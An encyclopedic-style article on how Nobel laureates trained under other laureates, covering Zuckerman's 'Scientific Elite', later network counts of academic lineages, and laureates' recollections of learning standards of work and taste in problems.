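# Apprenticeship lineages of Nobel laureates and the transmission of scientific standards

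## The Nobel Prize and Zuckerman's study of its American winners

In *Scientific Elite* (1977), the American sociologist Harriet Zuckerman reported that 48 of the 92 Nobel laureates who did their prize-winning work in the United States had trained under other laureates. The laureates she interviewed said these older scientists had taught them standards of work and a taste in problems more than techniques.

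Great scientists may produce more great scientists by teaching them how to judge, which would connect the two facts. But famous scientists can also pick the ablest students or help them win a prize later, and either habit could produce the same count. Telling these explanations apart requires some knowledge of how the prize works and how Zuckerman collected her evidence.

### How scientists win the prize

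Alfred Nobel, the Swedish inventor of dynamite, left most of his fortune to fund five annual prizes, three of them for science: physics, chemistry, and physiology or medicine. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences chooses the winners of the first two, and the Karolinska Institute, a medical university in Stockholm, chooses the winners of the third. The first prizes date from 1901. Zuckerman studied winners of these three prizes and left out the economics prize, which Sweden's central bank set up in 1968.

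Nobody can apply for a Nobel Prize. In physics, the Academy's committee sends confidential nomination forms to around 3,000 people each September and gets back about 250 to 350 different names, according to Nobel Prize Outreach, which handles public information about the prizes. The committee then asks outside experts about the preliminary candidates and writes a report with its recommendation. The Academy's physicists discuss the report, and in October the Academy takes a vote that cannot be appealed.

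The nomination rules matter a good deal for a study of teachers and students, because a physics laureate can nominate a former student every year for life. Past laureates in physics hold the right to nominate permanently, while most professors outside the Nordic countries can nominate only in years when the Academy selects their university or invites them personally. A member of the physics committee confirmed in The Conversation's *I helped select the Nobel laureates in physics* that the committee always consults former laureates but rotates many of its other invitations. Outsiders cannot see at the time whether laureates nominate their students, because the statutes of the Nobel Foundation keep nominations secret for at least 50 years. In 1977 the papers on most of the laureates Zuckerman studied were still closed to her.

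At most three people can share a prize. Of the 346 science prizes awarded up to 2023, 150 went to one person and 104 to three, according to Nobel Prize Outreach. The limit is awkward when large teams are involved, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The nomination and decision process* describes finding the key people behind a discovery as "demanding work". Lists of laureates therefore omit any fourth contributor. They also omit scientists who died before they could be chosen. The statutes have formally barred posthumous awards only since 1974, but no scientist had received one before then, as the two that were made were for literature and peace.

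Nobel's will calls for prizes to those who conferred the greatest benefit "during the preceding year", but the statutes allow older work if its significance became apparent only recently. The wait for a prize has grown very long. *The Nobel Prize delay* (Becattini, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) compared the year each laureate published the winning work with the year of the award.

| Field | Prize within 10 years: before 1940 | Prize within 10 years: after 1985 | Prize after more than 20 years: before 1940 | Prize after more than 20 years: after 1985 |
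|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 61% | 15% | 11% | 60% |
| Chemistry | 48% | 18% | 15% | 52% |
| Physiology or medicine | 45% | 9% | 24% | 49% |

Some scientists still win quickly. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier waited eight years for the 2020 chemistry prize, awarded for a method of editing genes, as Scientific American's *Nobel Prizes Are Taking Longer to Award Groundbreaking Research* noted in 2023. By contrast, Syukuro Manabe shared the 2021 physics prize for climate modelling he did in the 1960s, according to Scientific American's *Hidden Patterns Show Nobel Prize Science Trends*. Most of Zuckerman's laureates won between 1940 and 1972, so their waits probably fall between those of the two periods in the table.

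Researchers disagree about the cause of the long wait. Becattini and colleagues suspect that major discoveries in fundamental science have become rarer, so the committees go back to older work. Another possibility is that good discoveries now outnumber the prizes and form a queue. Either way, a long wait lets other people affect the outcome, because someone has to keep nominating the candidate. In Science News' *Nobel Prizes honor great discoveries — but leave much of science unseen*, the historian Nils Hansson put the time from first nomination to prize at 10 to 40 years.

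### What Zuckerman did

Zuckerman began working on the laureates as a graduate student at Columbia University, where she received her doctorate in 1965, according to the biography in Columbia University Libraries' *Harriet Zuckerman papers*. By July 1963 she was writing to laureates to request interviews, and the surviving transcripts are dated 1964.

Forty-one laureates agreed to be interviewed, out of a total of 55 or 56. Zuckerman gave the total as 55 in the abstract of a 1967 paper, while the description of the 1977 book gives 56 living laureates. Nobody seems to have explained the difference, but 55 is perhaps more reliable because it comes from her own paper, written soon after the interviews. The response rate is about three in four with either figure.

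Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist who had won in 1958 at 33, was among those who refused. Lederberg (1963) replied that he could not endorse the interview as "a constructive technique of collecting scientifically useful information", and referred Zuckerman to Eugene Garfield, a pioneer of citation indexing, instead. Fourteen years later he read her book in draft and wrote seven pages of comments. Lederberg (1977), in *Further critical comment on Scientific elite*, called the response rate astonishingly high, but he did not remember that he had refused.

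The interviews were mainly about collaboration. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP) archive record, *Nobel laureates on scientific research project* (1964), Zuckerman asked each laureate about the events that led to the discovery, the parts other people had played in it, and ties to other laureates and eminent scientists. The record lists 40 transcripts, one fewer than the number of interviews. They total nearly 1,700 pages and range from 12 pages for the chemist Melvin Calvin to 67 for the physicist Chen Ning Yang. Zuckerman did not set out to learn how scientists acquire judgment. In retrospect, Lederberg thought it a pity that she had focused more on cooperation and conflict than on the context of discovery.

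She also tailored her questions to each laureate, a method she explained for other researchers in *Interviewing an Ultra-Elite* (Zuckerman, 1972). This gets more out of busy and guarded scientists, but it makes counts of how many laureates made a given remark hard to interpret, since she may not have asked every laureate the same question.

Besides interviewing laureates, Zuckerman read biographies and autobiographies, examined the laureates' publications and the citations to them, and compared the laureates with other scientists. For the 1967 paper she used a matched sample and found that laureates published more and were more willing to collaborate at every stage of their careers. For the book she added published figures on average scientists and on eminent scientists who had not won a Nobel.

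The 92 laureates in Zuckerman's book are those who did their prize-winning work in the United States and won by 1972, including those who had died. The 41 laureates she interviewed are a different group, though the two overlap. They include at least three scientists who won for work done in Europe (Peter Debye, Rudolf Mössbauer and Albert Szent-Györgyi) and nobody who won after the interviews ended. The count of 48 comes from the first group and the testimony from the second, so the 48 did not all tell Zuckerman what they had learned.

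Zuckerman called the senior scientist in such a pair the master and the junior one the apprentice. An apprentice could be a student, a postdoctoral researcher or a junior collaborator, so the word covers very different amounts of contact. Apprentices who go on to train others extend the chain, and a chain of two or more generations is a lineage. A lineage made up only of laureates can leave out part of a scientist's training. Lederberg named Francis Ryan, a Columbia zoologist who never won a Nobel Prize, as his principal source. He added that Ryan had got much of the technical content from Edward Tatum, who shared the 1958 prize with Lederberg.

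### What a study of winners cannot show

Of the 92 winners, 48 had a laureate as master. A student deciding whether to join a laureate's laboratory needs different figures, namely how likely a laureate's students are to win the prize, and whether and by how much that exceeds the chance for equally able students who train elsewhere.

Facts about winners alone cannot settle that. If the masters of those 48 laureates had trained 480 people between them (an invented figure), one apprentice in ten would have won. If they had trained 4,800, it would have been one in a hundred. The count is 48 in both cases, and the student cannot learn from it how equally able people fared under other masters.

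Zuckerman had written in her draft that few of the young scientists in question had failed to become reasonably good ones. Lederberg asked whether she had "any data on the frequency of washouts" or was speculating, and wondered whether he had had more than his share of them. His question was fair, because a study that starts with prizewinners leaves out an apprentice who left science in the second year.

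A second missing group is the scientists who did work of the same quality but never won. Robert Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), which draws heavily on Zuckerman's interviews, calls them occupants of "the 41st chair", after the French Academy, which has only 40 seats. Merton's list includes Dmitri Mendeleev, who devised the periodic table, and Oswald Avery, who showed that genes are made of DNA. Avery died before the doubters accepted his finding, and the Karolinska Institute later said it regretted not awarding him the prize, according to American Heritage's *The Prizewinners*.

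Merton thought that the committees seldom honour poor work but cannot avoid passing over good work. If he is right, winning the prize is decent evidence that someone is an excellent scientist, but not winning is weak evidence of anything. The omissions distort a study of masters and their apprentices. A student of Avery, who never won, counts as having had no laureate master, however much Avery taught them. An apprentice who did prize-worthy work but was left out as the fourth member of a team counts as a non-winner.

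Zuckerman argued that scientific careers show an accumulation of advantage, in which early success brings resources and recognition that make later success more likely. Lederberg objected that her statistics did not prove this "without more explicit evidence that one advantage directly leads to another", since both might have the same source. The same objection applies to apprenticeship. A gifted and ambitious 24-year-old is more likely both to get into a laureate's laboratory and to make a great discovery, so the two would be correlated even if the master taught nothing. The matched sample is of limited help because it showed that laureates differ from other scientists in how much they publish and with whom, but not what made them different.

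Lederberg also objected to treating "the prize-winning work" as something a researcher can identify precisely. Some of Zuckerman's own interviews suggested that the cited discovery stood in for a larger body of work. Her study depends on identifying the winning work, because she selected the 92 laureates by where they did it. This problem probably matters less than the missing apprentices, because most laureates did most of their important work in one country, and adding or removing a few names would not change "about half" by much.

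### Technique, standards of work and taste

The laureates' testimony depends on an easily blurred distinction that a laboratory example can clarify. A biochemist wants to know whether a drug slows down an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction in the body. The biochemist runs an assay, a procedure that measures the amount or activity of a substance in a sample.

Running the assay is a technique, a procedure that one can name and teach explicitly. A protocol lists the quantities, temperature and waiting time, and a supervisor can see by the end of the afternoon whether a student has done it correctly. Methods of calculation are also techniques in this sense.

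Suppose the enzyme's activity drops by a third when the drug is present. The biochemist's standards of work, the sense of what counts as good enough evidence, argument or result, determine whether to believe the drop. One person repeats the measurement twice and starts writing the paper. Another worries that the drug is interfering with the dye that makes the reaction visible, and runs everything again with no enzyme in the tube. Written rules can require some of these checks but cannot list every way a result might mislead, and the biochemist eventually has to decide when to stop checking.

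Taste is the ability to tell, before the work is done, which problems are important and can be solved now. The enzyme may have no bearing on any disease or open question in biology, in which case even a flawless assay gives a trustworthy answer that nobody needed. Or the enzyme may matter a great deal, but the best available assay is ten times too crude to detect the effect, so even careful work gives no answer.

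Standards of work and taste together make up a scientist's judgment. A scientist can have one without the other. Some careful scientists spend decades on dull questions, while others are superb at choosing problems but produce results that nobody quite trusts. Some mistakes also take much longer to discover than others. A botched assay is usually noticed the same day, but a false result may last until another laboratory fails to repeat it. A scientist can take ten years to recognize a badly chosen problem, and often never does, because they never see what the other problem would have yielded.

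## How often laureates trained under other laureates

Zuckerman's figure of 48 of 92 laureates, or 52%, depends on her broad definition of "apprentice", which covers more than doctoral students. Researchers have since counted links between laureates in much larger databases and reported figures from 35% to 96%. These figures differ mostly because the researchers defined a link differently.

The phrase "under a laureate" is also partly hindsight, because Zuckerman found that these collaborations generally took place before either scientist had won the prize, according to *Identification of successful mentoring communities using network-based analysis of mentor–mentee relationships* (Chariker, Zhang and colleagues, 2017). The prize therefore cannot have drawn most apprentices to their masters, although the masters' reputations may have.

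A few masters had many laureate apprentices. Zuckerman credited Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus, with 11. Several of them, such as Niels Bohr and James Chadwick, did their prize-winning work in Europe and so are not among the 48 laureates she counted.

### Doctoral advisers and other masters

The number of laureate masters credited to Christian de Duve, a Belgian biochemist who shared the 1974 prize in medicine, depends on the definition used. In a recording for Web of Stories, an archive of filmed life stories, de Duve listed four laureates he had worked with: Hugo Theorell in Sweden, and Carl Cori, Gerty Cori and Earl Sutherland in the United States. He worked with them after qualifying in Belgium, where neither of the two mentors he named had won a prize. De Duve had at least three laureate masters by Zuckerman's definition, but would probably have none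 if only doctoral advisers counted. Sutherland is an arguable fourth, because de Duve also listed him among Cori's pupils, which makes him look more like a fellow apprentice.

In November 2015, Chariker and colleagues obtained the data behind the Academic Family Tree, a website where volunteers record who trained whom. They kept only the links between doctoral students and their advisers in the sciences, then selected the largest group of people connected by chains of these links. This group had 57,831 people, including 402 laureates. They left out small, separate groups that contained another 70 laureates.

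Of the 402 laureates, 142 (35%) had a direct link to another laureate and 260 had none. The 35% includes laureates who trained a winner but did not train under one, so it is not comparable with Zuckerman's 52%. The 142 laureates form 55 separate groups, and each group must include at least one person with no laureate adviser. That leaves at most 87 people, or 22% of the 402, who had a laureate as doctoral adviser. This 22% is a fairer comparison with Zuckerman's figure, which is more than twice as high.

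The definition is probably the main reason for this gap, but not the only one. Many of the earliest winners trained under scientists who died before the prize existed, whereas most of Zuckerman's laureates won after 1940. The volunteers' records are also incomplete. Between the download and the paper's publication, the volunteers added seven more links within the largest groups of laureates.

### Would chance produce as many links?

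Even if the Nobel committees drew names from a hat, a few laureates would turn out to have taught each other. Chariker and colleagues tested whether the real number of links exceeds what a draw like that would produce. They used a permutation test, which compares the real data with many shuffled copies:

1. They counted the laureates among each person's academic relatives. They did this for all ancestors (the adviser, the adviser's adviser and so on), for all descendants, for students and grandstudents, and for a "local family" of everyone within three links in any direction.
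2. They fitted a regression to see whether laureates had more laureate relatives than other people did. It allowed for the size of each person's academic family, since someone with 200 relatives has more chances of finding a laureate among them. It also allowed for people with no recorded ancestors or descendants at all.
3. They left every person and every link in place, but handed out the laureate labels at random. Then they counted the relatives and ran the regression again.
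4. They repeated the shuffle 1,000 times and worked out how often it gave a result at least as strong as the real one. If 3 shuffles in 1,000 did so, the p value was 0.003.

The shuffling is necessary because an ordinary significance test assumes independent observations. Those in a family tree are not independent, because one laureate with 30 students raises the count for all 30.

Laureates had more laureate relatives than non-laureates on all four measures. The p value was 0.003 for ancestors and below 0.001 for the other three measures (descendants, students and grandstudents, and local family). The median laureate had two other laureates within three links, while the median non-laureate had none. However, the median number of laureate ancestors was zero for both groups, so at least half of the laureates in this network did not descend from a laureate.

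The test rules out random assignment of the prizes, which is a weak alternative explanation. Random assignment can give the physics prize to a fifteenth-century physician, or to an ecologist, whose subject has no Nobel. Real laureates come mostly from a few subjects, decades and universities, and people who share all three often share an adviser too. A stricter test would shuffle the labels only among similar scientists, such as physicists who took doctorates at Cambridge in the 1920s. Chariker and colleagues could not restrict the shuffle by period because the database's only dates were the prize years. Volunteers probably also record the teachers and students of famous scientists more thoroughly than those of obscure ones, which would inflate the number of links between laureates.

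Still, the links are highly concentrated in a few places. At Cambridge, 13 laureates form a connected group over four generations, and at Columbia 10 do so over three. Even these groups leave out much of the laureates' training, because the network includes only doctoral links. Isidor Rabi, at the centre of the Columbia group, spent more than a year in Europe after his doctorate and met many physicists who later won the prize. Chariker and colleagues recommended including other kinds of mentoring in future work.

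### Nearly everyone in one tree

In *The Nobel Family* (2023), the economist Richard Tol traced the academic ancestors of all 727 people who had won a science or economics prize by 2022. He traced recent laureates through their doctoral advisers and earlier ones through looser kinds of mentoring. One family tree contained 696 of the 727. A 2024 analysis by the journal Nature, reposted as *How To Win A Nobel* (2024), added the 2023 winners and put 702 of 736 laureates in the same family.

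| Count | Laureates covered | What counts as a link | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerman | 92 who did their winning work in the US, to 1972 | Student, postdoc or junior collaborator | 48 (52%) had a laureate master |
| Chariker and colleagues | 402 in one network, to 2015 | Doctoral adviser or doctoral student | 142 (35%) had a direct link to another laureate |
| Tol | 727, economics included, to 2022 | Any chain of academic ancestry | 696 (96%) in one tree |
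| *How To Win A Nobel* | 736, economics included, to 2023 | Any chain of academic ancestry | 702 (95%) in one tree |

Tol also reports 360 professor–student pairs in which both people won, a figure much more comparable to Zuckerman's. If every pair involved a different student, just under half of the 727 would have had a laureate teacher. The true share must be lower, because some laureates had several laureate teachers. For example, all three of the economist Esther Duflo's professors won (*Nobel begets Nobel*, 2022).

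About four in five of the students in Tol's 360 pairs won in their teacher's field, whether or not economics is counted. Tol's text gives 255 same-discipline pairs, but that count leaves out economics, while the 360 includes it. His table lists 98 such pairs in physics, 66 in chemistry, 91 in medicine and 42 in economics, for a total of 297. The consistent figures are 297 of 360 with economics and 255 of 318 without it.

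Tol's total of 863 pairs, which includes grandstudents and remoter descendants, conflicts with his statement that the average laureate has 4.6 laureate ancestors. With 727 laureates, that average would give about 3,340 pairs, so the 863 is probably a count of something else. He also describes what the 360 counts in two ways, first as pairs and later as laureates whose students won, so it seems best to treat that figure as approximate.

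Sources disagree even on the totals for a single famous master. J. J. Thomson, the discoverer of the electron and Rutherford's teacher at Cambridge, trained nine physics laureates and two chemistry laureates according to *How To Win A Nobel*. Tol counts seven in physics and two in chemistry. Thomson is among the best-documented teachers in the history of physics, so the totals for lesser-known masters are probably no more reliable.

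### Why a distant ancestor proves little

A tree like this one, with 96% of the laureates in it, would probably appear even if teachers had no effect on anyone, so it is not strong evidence that greatness passes from teacher to student. Erik Hoel treats Nature's version roughly as such evidence in his essay *Yes, scientific progress depends on like a thousand people*, where he credits the connected network with a large part of the past century's progress.

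One reason is that academic families grow quickly. If each professor trains three students who become professors, the first will have 59,049 descendants in the tenth generation alone, more people than in Chariker's whole network. Real numbers would be lower, because many lines die out and others merge when a student has two advisers. But few people taught science in the seventeenth century and a great many do now, so a large share of today's scientists must descend from a small number of early professors.

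Tol's method also makes connections likely, because he kept adding a laureate's ancestors until they joined the main tree. That tree ended up 33 generations deep, with Erasmus at the top. *Rise of the Kniesians* (Tol, 2020), an earlier paper on economics alone, connected 82 of 87 laureates in a similar way. It traces both Simon Kuznets and Paul Samuelson, two of the first economists to win, to Christian Gottlob Heyne, an eighteenth-century classicist and archaeologist who probably had little influence on their economics.

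Emmanuel Stupanus, a seventeenth-century professor at Basel, is the nearest common academic ancestor of 668 of the 727 laureates. Tol describes him as best known for opposing empirical evidence in medicine. If masters do pass on their standards of work, someone between Stupanus and the laureates must have abandoned the standards he was taught.

The single tree doesn't allow a comparison with scientists who never won, but Chariker's data do. Michele Savonarola, a fifteenth-century physician, has 13,620 academic descendants in the network, and 73 of them (0.54%) are laureates. In the network as a whole, 402 of 57,831 people (0.70%) are laureates. At that rate Savonarola would have had about 95 laureate descendants, so his academic family did slightly worse than average. Tracing only the 73 laureates back to him would make his lineage look exceptional.

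Belonging to a large connected group does not distinguish laureates much. In Chariker and colleagues' filtered data, the largest group included 85% of the laureates and 71% of people overall. Better record-keeping for famous scientists might account for much of that difference.

Close links, however, are more common than chance would predict. About one person in 144 in Chariker's network is a laureate, so if laureates' advisers were picked at random from the network, fewer than 1% of laureates would have a laureate as any one adviser. The real figure is between 14% and 22%. The lower bound comes from the 55 groups, each of which contains at least one laureate with a laureate adviser, and the upper bound comes from the 87 mentioned earlier. Part of this excess arises because laureates train more people than most scientists do, but an excess remained after the regression accounted for the number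 of students and grandstudents.

So whatever connects laureates to each other operates over one link or a few, and the long lineages add almost no evidence of a connection. The close links are equally consistent with good teaching and with able people choosing each other. They also don't seem peculiar to the United States, since *Social stratification in science* (Bukodi et al., 2024) found the processes Zuckerman described in two case studies from Cambridge.

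### Are the links becoming rarer?

Tol concludes that laureates are less concentrated in academic families than they used to be. His three main pieces of evidence vary in quality.

Recent laureates have clearly had fewer laureate descendants than earlier ones. This was almost bound to happen, because a scientist who won in 2015 has had little time to train another winner, especially now that so many laureates wait more than 20 years for the prize.

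Tol also examined the laureates' own teachers. The share of laureates with no laureate ancestor started high because the first winners had studied before the prize existed. It has been roughly level since about 1950, although the number of earlier laureates who could have taught them keeps growing. The evidence from teachers is better because scientists finish their training long before they win the prize.

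The share of laureates who had neither a laureate professor nor a laureate fellow student has risen over the last 40 years or so. Tol takes this as a sign that the prize has opened up to people from outside the established academic lineages. He may be right, but the recent figures are incomplete because a teacher or fellow student can still win. Victor Ambros taught Craig Mello, who shared the 2006 prize in medicine. When Tol drew his tree, Mello had dozens of laureates among his more distant academic ancestors but no laureate professor. That changed when Ambros won in 2024, 18 years after Mello's prize.

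The growth of science could also explain any real decline. At most nine people can win the three science prizes in a year, while the number of working scientists has grown enormously since Zuckerman's laureates trained. Laureates must therefore teach a shrinking fraction of all scientists, so links between laureates would become rarer even if studying under a laureate helped a student as much as it did in 1930.

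Economics is the only field with a genealogy that runs to 2026. *The Process and Dynamics of the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economics, 1969-2026* (Dolton and Tol, 2026) covers all 101 economics laureates, but it uses the genealogical links to study which candidates win and does not give a new total of pairs. No published count for the three science prizes seems to go beyond 2023. Seven people won them in 2024 and nine in 2025, and Laboratory News' *Nobel Prizes 2026 science winners named* (2026) lists six more, so a new count would need to add 22 laureates.

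Any new count will still depend on how it defines a training link. John Clarke, Michel Devoret and John Martinis shared the 2025 physics prize for experiments they did together at Berkeley in the 1980s, when Martinis was Clarke's doctoral student and Devoret was a postdoctoral researcher in the group. Chariker's rule would add one link for that prize, and Zuckerman's would add two.

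## What apprentices said they learned from their masters

Nearly all the evidence about what apprentices learned from their masters comes from successful scientists' own accounts of their teachers, usually given decades later. Counts of training links show only who worked under whom.

Zuckerman's interviews are the best-known source. In 1968 Merton printed several passages from them without naming the speakers. He concluded that eminent scientists pass on techniques, information and theory, but that the norms and values they convey matter more. He also reported that 34 of 55 American laureates (62%) had worked as young men under a total of 46 laureates. The share was 52% among the 92 laureates in Zuckerman's book, perhaps because that group includes early winners, who had few laureates to learn from.

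Other scientists gave similar accounts outside Zuckerman's study. Hans Krebs, who won the 1953 prize in medicine for working out how cells get energy from food, lived in England and was not part of it. In a Newcastle lecture, translated into Spanish as *Cómo se hace un Científico*, Krebs (1967) tried to answer students who kept asking how to win a Nobel Prize. *Understanding “expert” scientists* (Dörfler and Eden, 2019) drew on long, loosely structured interviews with 19 eminent researchers. Seventeen had won Nobel Prizes, five of them in economics, and the other two had won a leading award in computer architecture.

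### Standards of work

Krebs worked in Berlin from age 25 to 29 with Otto Warburg, who won the 1931 prize for research on the enzyme that lets cells use oxygen. Krebs was certain that without Warburg he would never have reached the standard the Nobel committees look for.

Krebs explained that people judge their work against that of the people around them, so a fairly good scientist among weaker ones easily comes to feel excellent. Working next to someone much better corrects the mistake. In the English wording of his 1981 memoir, reprinted in Today in Science History's *Sir Hans Adolf Krebs Quotes*, "big people feel dwarfed in the company of giants", which Krebs thought a very useful feeling. If he was right, a master can raise an apprentice's standards without trying to teach, because the apprentice sees which results the master repeats and which he throws away.

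Krebs also said that Warburg had shown him how to ask the right kind of question, invent new tools for tackling it, criticize his own work ruthlessly, check facts carefully, and write clearly and briefly.

The biologist Seymour Benzer, who never won a Nobel Prize, got blunt advice from Max Delbrück, one of the founders of molecular biology, who wrote to Benzer's wife to tell Benzer to stop writing so many papers. "And I did stop", Benzer recalled, in a passage that Merton quotes. Unlike most testimony about standards, this is specific enough to check, because a historian could look for both the letter and the change in Benzer's behaviour. His account also fits those of laureates, who often told Merton they had scrapped papers that a journal would readily have taken.

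### Taste in problems

Merton reports that almost all the laureates stressed the importance of finding problems as well as solving them, and typically said they had learned this during their training. One recalled that a leading chemist "led me to look for important things" and away from endless detail or small gains in accuracy. Another said that a stay in a European laboratory gave him "a certain expansion of taste" and taught him that an unimportant experiment is as hard as an important one, and often harder.

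If a trivial experiment takes as many months as an important one, as this last remark suggests, a scientist saves no time by choosing it, and choosing well matters more than working hard. However, this argument leaves out risk. Early in his career, another laureate was offered a safe problem, the chemical analysis of certain materials. "You could not fail because the method was well established," he said. He instead chose a subject about which nothing was known, where he would have to create everything himself, and made one of his main contributions there. His example shows that such a gamble can succeed, but it doesn't show how often such gambles do.

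Krebs quoted Goethe's complaint that research stalls because people busy themselves with what is not worth knowing and with what nobody can know. Krebs believed that scientists learn from the great figures of science, not from books, how to avoid both mistakes.

Taste also involves patience. Merton describes laureates who did routine work while waiting for the next big problem, confident that they would recognize it. It is hard for others to tell this apart from having run out of ideas, which may be why an apprentice needs to see somebody wait and then succeed.

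### A style of thinking

Laureates were less specific about how their masters thought. According to Krebs, Otto Loewi, a pharmacologist who won in 1936, wrote that the students of the great nineteenth-century physiologists learned the habits of thought that science requires, such as choosing a subject, interpreting results and fitting them into what was already known. These habits are mostly standards of work and taste.

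Jacques Monod, a French biologist who won in 1965, went on a fellowship to the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan's laboratory in California, where he found a group whose members constantly exchanged ideas, speculated boldly and criticized each other harshly. He called it a revelation. A newcomer plausibly had to see these habits together, because harsh criticism on its own can stop people from proposing anything, but without it bold speculation produces a lot of nonsense.

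Some masters judged ideas without explaining why. Kenneth Arrow, an economics laureate, told Dörfler and Eden that he had to warn students off unpromising research, sometimes because somebody had already done the work and sometimes "because I can just see it doesn't work". A student who hears only the latter learns that the idea is bad but not how to recognize other bad ideas. Learning that probably takes many such judgments, and the interviewees thought a student needed about six years with a master.

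Dörfler and Eden also noticed that their interviewees moved very quickly between a whole problem and a single detail that might change it. The scientists did not mention this habit, and Dörfler and Eden inferred it from watching them talk and reading their work. It is unclear whether the scientists learned it from their masters, but if they did not notice such a prominent feature of their own thinking, their lists of what they had learned are probably incomplete too.

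In *Choose your mentors well* (2005), de Duve compared research to a medieval craft learned from a master. He was sure that someone who never worked with a master might never learn it, but he added, "What exactly it consists of, I can't tell you."

### Confidence

The laureate who spoke of an expansion of taste said he also gained "real self-confidence" in the same laboratory. Merton thought that working with eminent scientists showed talented beginners, in a way no lecture could, that they could aim high and still cope. They saw that even very good scientists fail repeatedly and success often comes late.

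Lederberg wanted Zuckerman to take this further. He thought teaching someone "how to live as a scientist" was as important as anything a master taught about research, because a young scientist has to fit the work into the rest of their life and keep going through irregular rewards and discouragements. He asked whether the masters came across as father figures in her interviews.

Krebs, by contrast, thought humility was perhaps the most important attitude a master passes on. The two accounts are compatible if the confidence is about which problems to attempt and the humility is about whether the results are right. A scientist probably needs both to take on difficult problems without publishing a lot of mistakes.

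Confidence is also the quality that a later prize is most likely to distort. Merton attributed the laureates' self-assurance to a combination of inborn character, early experience in creative laboratories and later recognition. Zuckerman interviewed them after that recognition, so their manner cannot show how confident they were at 25 or whether a master had made them confident.

### Techniques and facts

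The laureates put less emphasis on technique. Krebs said that students can learn technical skills from many teachers but need a distinguished one to learn how to use them, including how to judge what a method can and cannot do and how to improve it.

Technique was important even when a student could easily have learned it from another teacher. In the early 1930s Krebs worked out how the liver makes urea by measuring reactions in thin slices of tissue, a method he had learned in Warburg's laboratory. He could perhaps have learned it elsewhere, but without it Warburg's high standards would have been of little use to him.

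Technique can also pass from teacher to student, as judgment might. It passed from Edward Tatum to Francis Ryan, and from Ryan to Lederberg. Laureates may leave technique out of their recollections because everybody in their field now knows it, whereas they still regard good taste as rare.

Apprentices put factual knowledge last among the things they learned from their masters. Roy Glauber, who won the 2005 physics prize, told Dörfler and Eden that published knowledge is not enough. He said China had many brilliant scholars who read all the papers, yet little of this work had come from there. He thought this was because discoveries happen in "hot spots", where good researchers work closely together. The example is weak evidence, since Chinese scientists also lacked money and equipment for much of the twentieth century.

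### Different lessons in one lineage

If masters pass on their standards, the same standards should reappear down a lineage. Krebs traced his own lineage of chemists and biochemists from Claude Berthollet through Joseph Gay-Lussac, Justus von Liebig, August Kekulé, Adolf von Baeyer, Emil Fischer and Warburg to himself. The last four won Nobel Prizes, although Fischer won his in 1902, three years before his teacher, Baeyer. Krebs said that each teacher and student had done research together for years, which makes these links stronger than many of those in Tol's tree of laureates.

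Three of the apprentices described what they had learned:

| Apprentice | Master | Main lesson, as the apprentice recalled it |
|---|---|---|
| Kekulé | Liebig | Work extremely hard, even at the risk of ruining your health |
| Warburg | Fischer | Attack the great unsolved problems, and force a solution with countless experiments and little critical hesitation |
| Krebs | Warburg | Ask the right question, criticize yourself ruthlessly and check the facts |

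Kekulé took his lesson literally and claimed he slept only three or four hours a night for many years. Krebs thought this went too far.

The lessons differ, and those of Warburg and Krebs sound almost opposed. Warburg may have hesitated little before an experiment and criticized the result severely afterwards, in which case Krebs saw the half of the method that Warburg did not mention. Each apprentice may also have remembered whatever he had most lacked when he arrived. In either case, the lineage gives little support to the idea that one set of standards passed unchanged from Liebig to Krebs.

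Liebig wrote that Gay-Lussac's decision to take him on determined the course of his life. About a century later, Warburg called personal contact with great scientists the most important event in a young scientist's career. Krebs took the similarity between these accounts as confirmation of a great teacher's importance. But famous scientists who write about their lives are expected to thank a great teacher, so the similarity may partly reflect that convention.

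### From Brodie to Pert

Robert Kanigel's *Apprentice to Genius* (1986) follows a more recent American lineage, in which a habit of work is easier to trace. It runs from Bernard Brodie to Julius Axelrod, then to Solomon Snyder and Candace Pert, all of whom studied how drugs and other chemicals act on the body, especially the brain. James Shannon gave Brodie his start while directing research at a New York hospital, and later ran the National Institutes of Health, the main American agency for medical research.

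Researchers in this line shared the habit of trying an experiment at every opportunity. They did not wait until the theory was clear, and they accepted being wrong some of the time. This makes sense when experiments are quick and the theory is poor, because a few days at the bench will settle more than a month of argument. It would be a bad rule for a physicist whose one experiment takes five years to build. So a standard that a master passes on may be good only for certain problems, and an apprentice who changes fields may have to unlearn it.

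The work itself was mostly a matter of measuring where a substance goes and what becomes of it:

- In the 1940s Brodie and Axelrod studied what the body does with an old painkiller, acetanilide. They found that it turns into acetaminophen, the drug now sold as Tylenol.
- Axelrod later studied noradrenaline, a chemical that nerve cells use to send signals, and showed that nerve endings take it back up after releasing it. He shared the 1970 prize in medicine.
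- In the early 1970s Pert, then Snyder's doctoral student, used a radioactively labelled drug to show that brain tissue contains receptors to which opiates bind.

Judgment is also hard to separate from technique in these examples. Each generation inherited a willingness to try things quickly along with chemical methods that made quick trials possible. Without the methods, that willingness might have produced only many inconclusive experiments.

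Two of the three master-apprentice pairs in this line quarrelled over credit. Axelrod came to feel that Brodie had taken too much of the credit for discovering liver enzymes that break down drugs. In 1978 Snyder and two other scientists won the Lasker Award, a major American prize for medical research, for work on opiates, and Pert protested publicly at her exclusion. Yet all three apprentices acknowledged that they owed much to their teachers. Such disputes are likely wherever an apprentice does the experiments in a famous person's laboratory, because both can sincerely believe they made the main contribution.

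Only Axelrod won a Nobel Prize, so a count of laureates who trained under laureates would include none of these links. No famous master accounts for the style of Brodie, who began the lineage. He had dropped out of high school, boxed and gambled before he discovered science. Axelrod was 43 when he received his doctorate. Neither man had the kind of early record that usually gets a student into a leading laboratory, although that does not show they lacked talent.

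Kanigel chose this lineage because it succeeded. There were probably other laboratory heads who told their students to try the quick experiment and not to fear being wrong, and whose students produced many unrelated results. Few people would want to write or read a book about them, though it would be a useful comparison.

### How far to trust the testimony

The apprentices were recalling events from long ago, and they knew how their careers had turned out. Krebs was 66 when he described what he had learned from Warburg in his twenties. De Duve was 87 and looking back about sixty years. Winning a prize can lead an apprentice to remember a master's harsh remark as a valuable lesson, while an apprentice who gave up might remember the same remark as cruelty.

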